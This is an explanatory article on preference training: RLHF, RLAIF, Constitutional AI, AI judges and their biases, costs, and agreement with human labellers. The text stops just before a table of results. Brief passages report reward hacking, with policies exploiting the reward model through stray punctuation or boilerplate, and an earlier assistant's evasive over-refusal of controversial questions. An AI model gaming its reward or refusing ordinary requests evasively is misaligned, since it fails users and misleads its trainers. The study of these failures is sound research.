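# Replacing human preference labels with AI feedback: RLAIF and the Zephyr recipe

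## Preference training and the idea of using AI labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between responses. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair. Training on thousands of these pairs makes the model more likely to write the kind of response that people pick. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure, except that a second language model, called the judge, marks the better response. Using a judge costs far less than paying people, but a model trained on the judge's choices may not learn to write the responses that people prefer.

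### Why models learn from comparisons

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model outputs George W. Bush, then continues off topic with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the numbering of the year 2009.

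The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good answers. This helps a good deal, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that SFT doesn't distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to imitate the bad examples in the data along with the good. Somebody also has to write the examples, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. They add that qualities like tone or creativity have no single correct answer to copy.

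Training on comparisons predates chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for tasks that people can recognize when done well but cannot demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with a very non-human body. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

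Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to text, collecting 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by SFT. For their larger preference-trained model, longer summaries explained about a third of the advantage over SFT.

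### The three stages of RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that most later work follows. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors, and called the resulting model InstructGPT.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to reproduce them. The resulting model's responses were good enough to be worth comparing.

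Next they trained a reward model, which gives any response a single score. It is a language model whose final layer, which would normally predict the next word, is replaced by one that outputs the score. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses, which yielded between six and 36 pairs per prompt.

No labeller ever supplies that number, so training has to work back from choices to scores. It does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

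$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess. The gap between two responses' scores estimates the chance that a person picks one over the other, just as the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

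Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, that a labeller picks A. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient nearly three times as large. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same figures, because only the difference matters. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

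The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, now called the policy, generates a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts without further human labels, because the reward model's scores replaced the labellers' judgments.

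The policy does not chase the score alone. Leaving aside refinements, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the SFT model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x))$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that is 20 times likelier under the policy than under the SFT model loses 0.3 of reward. A response that is 22,000 times likelier loses 1.0, which equals the gap between A and B above.

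The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy, trained on a limited set of responses, and its scores can be badly wrong for responses very different from those. Without the penalty, training tends to push the policy towards text that scores very well but reads badly, which researchers call reward hacking. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto one type of response. The penalty does not fully prevent reward hacking. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google comparison of the two methods, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained with the penalty and still got summaries that ended in stray full stops and spaces, possibly because of reward hacking.

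### What the judge replaces, and why people wanted it to

RLAIF changes one step of this process by having an AI judge, rather than a human labeller, read two responses and choose between them. Models still generate the responses, and the SFT stage, reward model, reinforcement learning and penalty work as before. AI labels can also replace human labels in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

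Replacing human labels with AI labels changes little in the pipeline, because the loss has the same form whether a person or a model chose the preferred answer. But it greatly changes what the policy learns from. If the AI judge favors long answers, the reward model will reward them too, and no later stage corrects this bias.

The most obvious reason to accept that risk is money. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Using 2023 prices, Lee and colleagues estimated 67 cents for a human label and 6 cents for an AI label. The two estimates count different things (Lee and colleagues left out the cost of training annotators, for example), but the saving seems to have grown from tenfold to a hundredfold.

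Human labels are also slow to collect. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a smaller vendor contract, worth around half a million dollars, might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw out a good part of the early ones. Buyers need to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. The delay matters because the most useful pairs are made of on-policy responses (those from the model in training or a closely related one), and the model may have changed by the time the labels arrive. An AI judge can label new responses as soon as the model generates them.

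Then there is disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' project managed 73%. To get a feel for that number, assume that every pair has a truly better response and that each labeller finds it independently 84% of the time. They would then agree on about 73% of pairs, and roughly one label in six would be wrong. (Real disagreement is partly a matter of taste, so "wrong" is too strong for some of it.)

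An AI judge can label more consistently than human annotators, but its labels can still be wrong. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over many thousands of pairs, but a consistent bias remains and the policy learns it.

The last reason is that little human preference data is available to reuse. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent sets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections. Data vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to publish the data. A new team without a budget for human labels therefore has good reason to use a model to generate them.

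### Constitutional AI

The term RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic addressed a more specific problem than labeling cost. The company's earlier assistant had been trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that declines harmful requests and explains why. They also wanted to put the training goals in a form people could read, since nobody can read and summarize tens of thousands of labels, and to be able to change those goals without collecting the labels again.

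"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" sets out its goals in a "constitution" of 16 principles for comparing responses, which it describes as chosen in a fairly ad hoc way. Under one of them, the judge picks the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

Bai and colleagues started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, which usually complied with requests designed to elicit harmful responses. They then told the model to criticize its own response using a written principle and to rewrite it. In their example, the model first recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy, and the rewrite advises against it. After four rounds for each prompt, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful responses.

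The next stage used AI labels. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge model received both as a multiple-choice question, along with one principle drawn at random. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. At Lambert's 2026 prices, they would have cost at least $180,000 from human labelers and less than $2,000 from a frontier model.

The process still relied on people. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on those comparisons mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and the model that produced the critiques had been trained to be helpful using human labels. Only the human labels for harm had been replaced. The rest of the pipeline was the same as in RLHF.

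Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models judged the new ones more harmless than those trained on human harm labels, with little loss of helpfulness. Bai and colleagues themselves found the new models almost never evasive. The experiment can't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the labeller was only one of several differences. The new models began reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, while the older type began from a plain pretrained one. Also, the workers who gave the human harm labels had not been told to mark down evasive answers, but the workers in the final test had. Lee and colleagues likewise note that Bai and colleagues did not directly compare human and AI feedback, which would have meant training on each for the same task with all else equal.

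Reward hacking also occurred here. Models trained for too long became harsh, or added boilerplate to most of their answers to harmful prompts, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". One fix was to rewrite some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labels, the same change would have required new instructions and a new round of labelling.

### Two different aims

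People may use AI feedback to predict what human labellers would have chosen, without the expense of asking them. They may instead use it to apply written principles, whatever labellers would have chosen. Discussions of AI feedback often conflate these two goals.

Whether an AI judge is meant to imitate human labellers or apply a set of principles matters when the judge and the labellers disagree. For example, labellers might compare two replies to a harmful request, one evasive and one that declines and gives reasons, and prefer the evasive one, as Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers often did. If the judge prefers the other reply, its choice is wrong if it was meant to imitate the labellers but right if it was meant to apply Bai and colleagues' principles.

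The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two labellers make the same choice. It is the natural test of how well a judge imitates human labellers, and Lee and colleagues use it that way. It can mislead when the judge is supposed to apply written principles. The judge may agree with people because it has picked up a habit the principles were meant to remove, or disagree because it is following them. The better test would be whether its choices fit the principles.

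In practice the aims overlap. Very few cases can be settled by a phrase like "wise, ethical, polite and friendly" alone, so the AI judge's labels also depend on what it learned in training, much of which came from people. Bai and colleagues also still relied on crowdworkers to decide whether the method had worked.

### AI feedback in 2026

By 2026, AI feedback is ordinary practice. Lambert calls RLAIF a default method in post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a usable one, and writes that Anthropic has continued to use Constitutional AI and to revise the constitution. Besides labeling pairs, AI judges now grade responses during training against rubrics, which are lists of criteria often written for a single prompt. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with rubric-graded or automatically checkable rewards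 as a standard stage of post-training.

In NVIDIA's reports on its own models, human and AI feedback have become hard to separate. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a judge to predict preference rankings and helpfulness scores, using human preferences from the public comparison site Arena, the HelpSteer3 dataset, and some synthetic safety data. The judge then served as the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which a judge built on Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, compared every pair of responses the policy wrote to a prompt. Eight responses would make 28 comparisons per prompt, far too many for people to judge throughout a training run. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported scoring the policy's responses against a fixed response from another company's model, averaging over several rubrics, and adding newly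 collected preference data.

NVIDIA calls all of this RLHF, although the human choices are used to train a judge model, whose own choices then train the policy. Lambert writes that, for the latest models in general, the exact balance between human and AI preference data is unknown.

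## Getting a preference label from a language model

An ordinary language model can act as a judge without special training. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, in versions that could follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning. They gave the model a prompt that ended just before the answer, then measured how likely it was to continue with "1" or "2" instead of having it write a reply.

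### The prompt

The prompt opens with a preamble that sets the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, a short preamble describes the model as an expert rater and includes an instruction to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. A longer one is more like the instructions that human labellers get. It defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality before giving the same instruction.

Optional worked examples follow the preamble. Each contains a post, two summaries and the right answer, sometimes with the reasoning behind it. The post to label and its two summaries come next. The prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", so that the natural next token (a word or piece of a word) is a digit.

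For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues reversed the question and asked the judge which of two responses was more harmful. They then labeled the response it picked as the rejected one.

### Soft labels

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose it gives "1" a probability of 60% and "2" a probability of 15%, with the rest spread over other tokens. Lee and colleagues ignore the rest and rescale these two so that they add up to 1. In their terms, this is a softmax over the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$:

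$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

Since $e^{\ell_1}$ is the probability of "1", the result is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8, and the pair gets the soft label [0.8, 0.2]. A hard label, which records only the choice, would be [1, 0].

The soft label separates a narrow preference from a clear one, and the reward model can learn the difference. If $p$ is the judge's probability for the first response and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second, the loss becomes

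$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

With a hard label, $p$ is 1 and the second term disappears, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap, even if the two responses were almost equally good. With $p$ at 0.6, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41 and rises beyond it. With $p$ at 0.95, the best gap is 2.94. A single human choice can't show how close the two responses are in quality. Having several people label the same pair could, but it would cost several times as much.

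In Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiments, soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the judge answered without reasoning first. The researchers suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that a choice made with 80% confidence was right about 80% of the time.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested the idea more widely in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, comparing a judge's single most likely answer with the probability-weighted average of its possible answers. On datasets of labelled pairs, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored each response separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs, and the averages were 69% accurate on those pairs.

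### Position bias

A language model's preference label depends partly on which response comes first in the prompt. The standard remedy is to query the model twice, swapping the order of the responses, and average the two results.

Suppose the judge gives response A 0.8 when A comes first, but only 0.4 when the order is swapped, leaving 0.6 for B. Either query alone would be misleading, because the judge picks whichever response comes first: A is a clear winner in the first query, and B wins in the second. Averaging A's two scores cancels the lean of 0.2 towards the first slot and gives 0.6, a slight preference for A.

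Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position both times. PaLM 2 L, the largest version, did so on 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 S on 21% and PaLM 2 XS on 56%. A judge choosing at random would do so on half of them. When they repeated a position, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second.

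Newer judges also show position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) applies the same measure to four judges and reports rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 when the judge has to pick a winner. These rates don't show that the newer judges are worse than PaLM 2 L, because Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeller was confident. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), position bias occurs mostly on pairs that are close in quality, so their 18% would probably have been higher on a full set.

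Model size is only part of the explanation. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs after a swap, while a newer Qwen model half its size did so on 44.4%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judges and finds less bias in reasoning and frontier models. It measures bias as the gap between the first slot's share of wins and 50%, which ranges from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure detects only a net preference for one slot, so a judge that wrongly favored the first slot on some pairs and the second on equally many others would score zero.

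A developer needs to test a particular judge before correcting for its position bias, because the bias varies between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the later position in 87% of the 908 samples where order affected its verdict. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such samples, and its preference for one position was much weaker.

The method of combining the two answers also affects accuracy. Wang and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B choose the first response, the second or a tie. When they took a verdict from each order and then combined the verdicts, contradictory ones cancelled out, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, was 56.7%. Accuracy was 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a verdict, as Lee and colleagues do. A judge that contradicts itself often gives its choice a higher probability in one order than in the other,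 and averaging makes use of that difference.

Swapping does nothing about a preference for longer responses or for the judge's own writing, because those stay the same in either order.

### What makes the labels better

To choose among prompts, Lee and colleagues checked the labels from PaLM 2 L against existing human labels, on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. These are some of the agreement rates:

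| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short preamble only | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short preamble, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short preamble, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed preamble only | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed preamble, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt for each task beat the short preamble by 1.9 points on summaries, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. (The paper's text gives 1.7 for harmlessness, but its table shows 2.7.) These gains are small, and with samples of this size, a difference of a point or less could be due to chance.

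Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the judge writes a short explanation before choosing, helped most reliably. The researchers first replace the prompt's ending with a request to discuss the two responses. They then add the judge's explanation to the original prompt, put back "Preferred Summary=" and read off the probabilities as before. The explanations were not always sound. In one, the judge rejected a summary for a claim it did not contain, that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college.

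Detailed instructions helped with summaries but made little difference elsewhere. Lee and colleagues suggest that summarization is the more complex task, while helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to grasp without definitions.

Worked examples helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed preamble cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. To check whether a poor choice of examples was to blame, the researchers tried ten different single examples with the short preamble. The best only matched the 76.1% that the judge reached without examples.

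Agreement also fell when the researchers had the judge write 16 explanations with some randomness and averaged the resulting labels. It was 78.0% with one explanation and no randomness, 76.2% with 16 explanations at the lowest randomness setting, and 72.8% at the highest. Using four explanations instead of 16 hardly changed the result, so the randomness probably caused the drop, perhaps by producing worse explanations.

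That finding may not carry over to newer judges. Lambert notes that some later work gets better judgments from repeated sampling, and the technique is still in use. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen-3-32B about each pair 32 times in random order and took the majority vote. On average, 91.9% of the votes matched the majority for helpfulness pairs and 88.1% for summary pairs, though consistent labels can still be wrong.

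The size of the judge affected its agreement with human preferences more than any change of prompt did. On summaries, agreement was 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS, 73.8% for S and 78.0% for L. Position bias may explain part of the smallest model's lower agreement. Using a large judge also takes less compute than it might seem, because it labels the pairs before reinforcement learning starts and the much smaller reward model does the scoring after that. Whether 78% agreement is high depends on how often people agree with one another.

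### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues based their estimate of 6 cents per label on the price of GPT-4, although PaLM 2 had done the actual labelling. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the explanation 61. In 2023, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, and each pair needed two queries because of the swap:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.057$$

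The cost estimate for a human label uses Google Cloud's annotation price of about 11 cents per 50 words. A post with its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one label costs about 67 cents.

The AI cost estimate is too low for the procedure described, because reading the probabilities after an explanation requires sending the prompt through the model again with the explanation attached. Without a discount for repeated text, this raises the cost to about 11 cents, still a sixth of the human price.

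The table below applies the original formula to the 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset, using current prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. It assumes the same token counts for every model.

| Labeller | Cost per label | Cost of 92,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human, 2023 | $0.67 | $61,600 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $0.057 | $5,300 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.018 | $1,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.009 | $840 |
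| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.0045 | $420 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0002 | $21 |

Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, such as labelling. But 61 tokens is a very short explanation by current standards. If Opus 5.5 wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each query, a label would cost 4.7 cents and the full set about $4,300, not far below the 2023 figure. Longer reasoning can therefore use up much of the saving from lower prices.

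Open models also cost far less than human annotators. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost at 1 cent per helpfulness pair and 1.9 cents per summary pair, including writing the prompt and both responses and making all 32 judgments. They estimate that a comparable human example costs at least $1.30, counting only the annotators' labor.

### How judges have changed since

Lambert writes that developers now more commonly have the judge explain its reasoning and then state a choice, instead of reading the probabilities it assigns to two tokens.

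However, reasoning tends to destroy the soft label. The judge has usually named a winner in its explanation before it reaches the verdict, so the verdict just repeats that choice. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to measure a judge's uncertainty from the probabilities of its verdict, which failed for this reason. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o ranked pairs from RewardBench, the average spread of its judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. Anthropic's researchers had met the same problem in the Constitutional AI work, and got their best results by forcing every label produced with reasoning into the range from 40% to 60%.

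Reasoning seems to make some judges' verdicts more accurate, but not others'. Using the average judgment, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was slightly less accurate with reasoning (88.6%) than without it (90.5%), while Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with it (74.2% against 68.6%). They asked only for brief explanations, from models that predate today's long reasoning, so their results are weak evidence of how much a current reasoning model gains.

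Some developers train the judge to reason. A generative reward model writes out its evaluation as text instead of computing a score directly (*RRC*, 2026). The model in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares two responses on criteria such as accuracy, harmlessness and level of detail. It is instructed not to let the responses' order or length influence it, and it may not declare a tie. *RM-R1* (2025) starts from an ordinary instruction-following model, trains it on high-quality examples of reasoning about pairs of responses, and then improves it with reinforcement learning. *Think-RM* (2025) trains its judge similarly but with longer reasoning. One version of that judge rates its preference from −3 to 3, with no zero, which keeps some of the information lost when a judge only picks the better response.

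Training a judge this way requires pairs whose correct label is already known, so it still needs trusted labels. Lambert thinks custom judges are generally unnecessary, except for work that depends on private information, because the leading models already get extensive training for this task. NVIDIA evidently sees more value in custom judges, since it has trained some for its Nemotron models.

The larger change is scoring against rubrics, which break the vague question of which response is better into narrower ones. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, with a ten-item rubric. Two of the items are that the response includes exactly five artifacts and that each comes from a different culture and period. A language model often writes the rubric too.

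In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the judge answers yes or no for each criterion. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If a rubric lists three desirable features worth 5, 3 and 2 points and one mistake worth −2, a response with the first two features and the mistake scores (5 + 3 − 2)/10, or 0.6. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a looser variant, in which the judge reads the whole list and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Either kind of score can be used directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, or to build preference pairs in which the higher-scoring response is the chosen one. UltraFeedback, a large AI-labelled dataset, builds pairs from scores for four responses at a time.

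*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small trial of rubric scores as rewards, on 402 prompts with an average of about seven expert-curated criteria each. After 25 training steps, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and responses became a third shorter. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because step 25 was the best of ten checkpoints on those same 81 prompts. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. The judge cost about $12 for the full 50 steps.

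Adding up points can give the same score to responses that may differ greatly in quality. In the example above, a response with only the 5-point feature and one with only the other two features both score 0.5. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) also object that fixed points ignore how well a criterion separates the responses at hand. A criterion that every response meets gives the policy nothing to learn from. Their method estimates quality from the pattern of verdicts and selects which criteria to check, since judging a full rubric takes more requests as the rubric grows. With a small Qwen model as the policy, the method scored an average of 1.7 points higher across four test sets than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on the hardest criteria in medicine and science.

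## Checking AI labels against human judgement

Before replacing human labels with an AI judge's, a developer can test the judge on a small sample. The developer draws pairs at random from the set that needs labels, has several people label each pair independently, and runs the judge on the same pairs. The developer can then compare how often the judge agrees with a person to how often two people agree.

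The sample has to resemble the pairs the judge will label, since a judge that does well on summaries may do badly on code. People as well as the judge should see the responses in shuffled order. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or the annotators may have favoured the response they read last.

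An agreement rate measured on a small sample is imprecise. For a rate $a$ measured on $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 75% agreement, the margin is 8.5 percentage points with 100 pairs, 4.2 with 400, and 1.4 with 3,500, which is about how many pairs Lee and colleagues used for each task.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who flip coins will agree on half of all pairs, so an agreement rate of 60% is much less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa removes the part of the agreement that chance would produce:

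$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each labeller chose answers at random but in their usual proportions. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

With two options, each chosen half the time, $p_e$ is 50%, and an agreement rate of 78% gives a kappa of 0.56. If labellers can also declare a tie and use all three options equally often, $p_e$ falls to 33%. An agreement rate of 60% then gives a kappa of 0.40, the same as 70% agreement without ties. So we can't directly compare raw agreement rates from studies that allow ties with those from studies that don't.

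Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. Suppose two labellers each mark 90% of responses as harmless. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so an agreement rate of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17.

Weighted kappa measures agreement between labels that record how strong a preference is. HelpSteer2-Preference uses six labels, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0 for ties. The weighting squares the distance between two labels, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1. The raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate.

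### The ceiling set by human disagreement

No judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. The highest agreement a judge can reach depends on why those people disagree, and we can't infer the reason from their agreement rate alone.

Ouyang and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both found that labellers agree with each other roughly 73% of the time. Carelessness could explain this rate, as in the earlier example of labellers who each find the truly better response 84% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$). In that case, a perfect judge would agree with a single labeller whenever the labeller is right, so the ceiling is 84%, well above the rate at which people agree with each other.

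The other explanation is that people's tastes differ. Suppose everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and people split evenly on the remaining 54%. Two labellers again agree 73% of the time, since $0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73$. But no judge can match a randomly chosen person more than half the time on the evenly split pairs, so a judge's overall agreement with that person can't exceed 73%.

If differences in taste explained all the disagreement between labellers, no judge could agree with individual labellers 78% of the time. If carelessness explained all of it, a judge with that agreement rate would pick the better response 91% of the time, making it more reliable than the labellers it is checked against.

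Collecting more labels per pair helps to distinguish carelessness from differences in taste. With five labellers, carelessness would produce a three-to-two split on 18% of pairs, and taste would produce one on 34%.

Checking a judge against a majority vote also raises its measured agreement. In the carelessness example, the majority of three labellers is right 93% of the time. A judge exactly as good as one labeller would agree with another individual on 73% of pairs but with the majority on 79%, only because the majority's labels are less noisy. A judge's agreement with a majority should therefore be compared only with a person's agreement with the same kind of majority.

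### The 78% judge

Lee and colleagues got their best agreement rate on summaries, 78.0%, with PaLM 2 L. They compared it with the 73–77% agreement rate among people from Stiennon and colleagues, and concluded that the judge did well in absolute terms. On a quick reading, the judge appears to match people or slightly beat them.

The human agreement range is an estimate for the whole dataset, but Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, with a score of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on the dataset's scale. These pairs tend to be easier for everybody, so two people would probably agree on them more than 73–77% of the time.

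HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much filtering can raise measured agreement. It kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. This raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843, and dropping pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but the higher figures no longer measure how well people agree, because filtering removed much of the disagreement.

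Suppose half of the summary pairs passed Lee and colleagues' filter. If the judge agreed with people on 78% of those and 62% of the rest, its overall rate would be 70%, below the human range. If it agreed on 75% of the rest, the overall rate would be 76.5%, inside the range. The published figures fit either case. To settle the question, Lee and colleagues would have had to run the judge on unfiltered pairs or have more people label the filtered ones.

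The filter also makes the tasks harder to compare. Lee and colleagues applied it only to summaries, so PaLM 2 L's higher agreement with humans there than on helpfulness (69.1% at best) and harmlessness (72.1%) may come partly from easier pairs. These caveats don't show that PaLM 2 L is a bad judge. Testing a policy trained on its labels gives better evidence than measuring its agreement with human labels.

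### GPT-4 and three students

In *UltraFeedback* (2024), Cui, Yuan and colleagues had people and the judge label the same pairs. They took 100 pairs from their own dataset and 100 each from the test sets of AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. GPT-4 and three students compared the responses in all 400 pairs, with ties allowed. They agreed at these rates:

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 |
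|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.2% | 60.8% | 59.1% |
| Student 1 | | 58.1% | 54.7% |
| Student 2 | | | 55.4% |

GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and pairs of students agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. Cui and colleagues report slightly higher averages for the students because they include each student's agreement with GPT-4. Each rate in the table has a margin of error of about five points, so the safest reading is that GPT-4 agreed with a student about as often as another student did. With chance agreement at 33%, kappa is about 0.40 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for the students, so agreement was not very high in either case.

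GPT-4 matched the majority vote of the three students on 68.6% of pairs. Each student was compared with the majority vote of GPT-4 and the other two students, and they matched it on 60.3%, 63.3% and 62.0% of pairs. Cui and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4 better reflects people's collective preferences, but only GPT-4 was compared with a majority of three people. Measuring how well a person predicts such a majority would have required a fourth person. Some rise above 59.7% was to be expected anyway, since a majority vote is less noisy than one student's judgement.

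### Similar averages, different verdicts

Cui and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts on their own model, UltraLM-13B-PPO, which they had trained with a reward model based on UltraFeedback. Its opponents were older OpenAI models. They dropped pairs on which the three students gave three different verdicts, which left 266 pairs from the three outside test sets. The model's win rates were:

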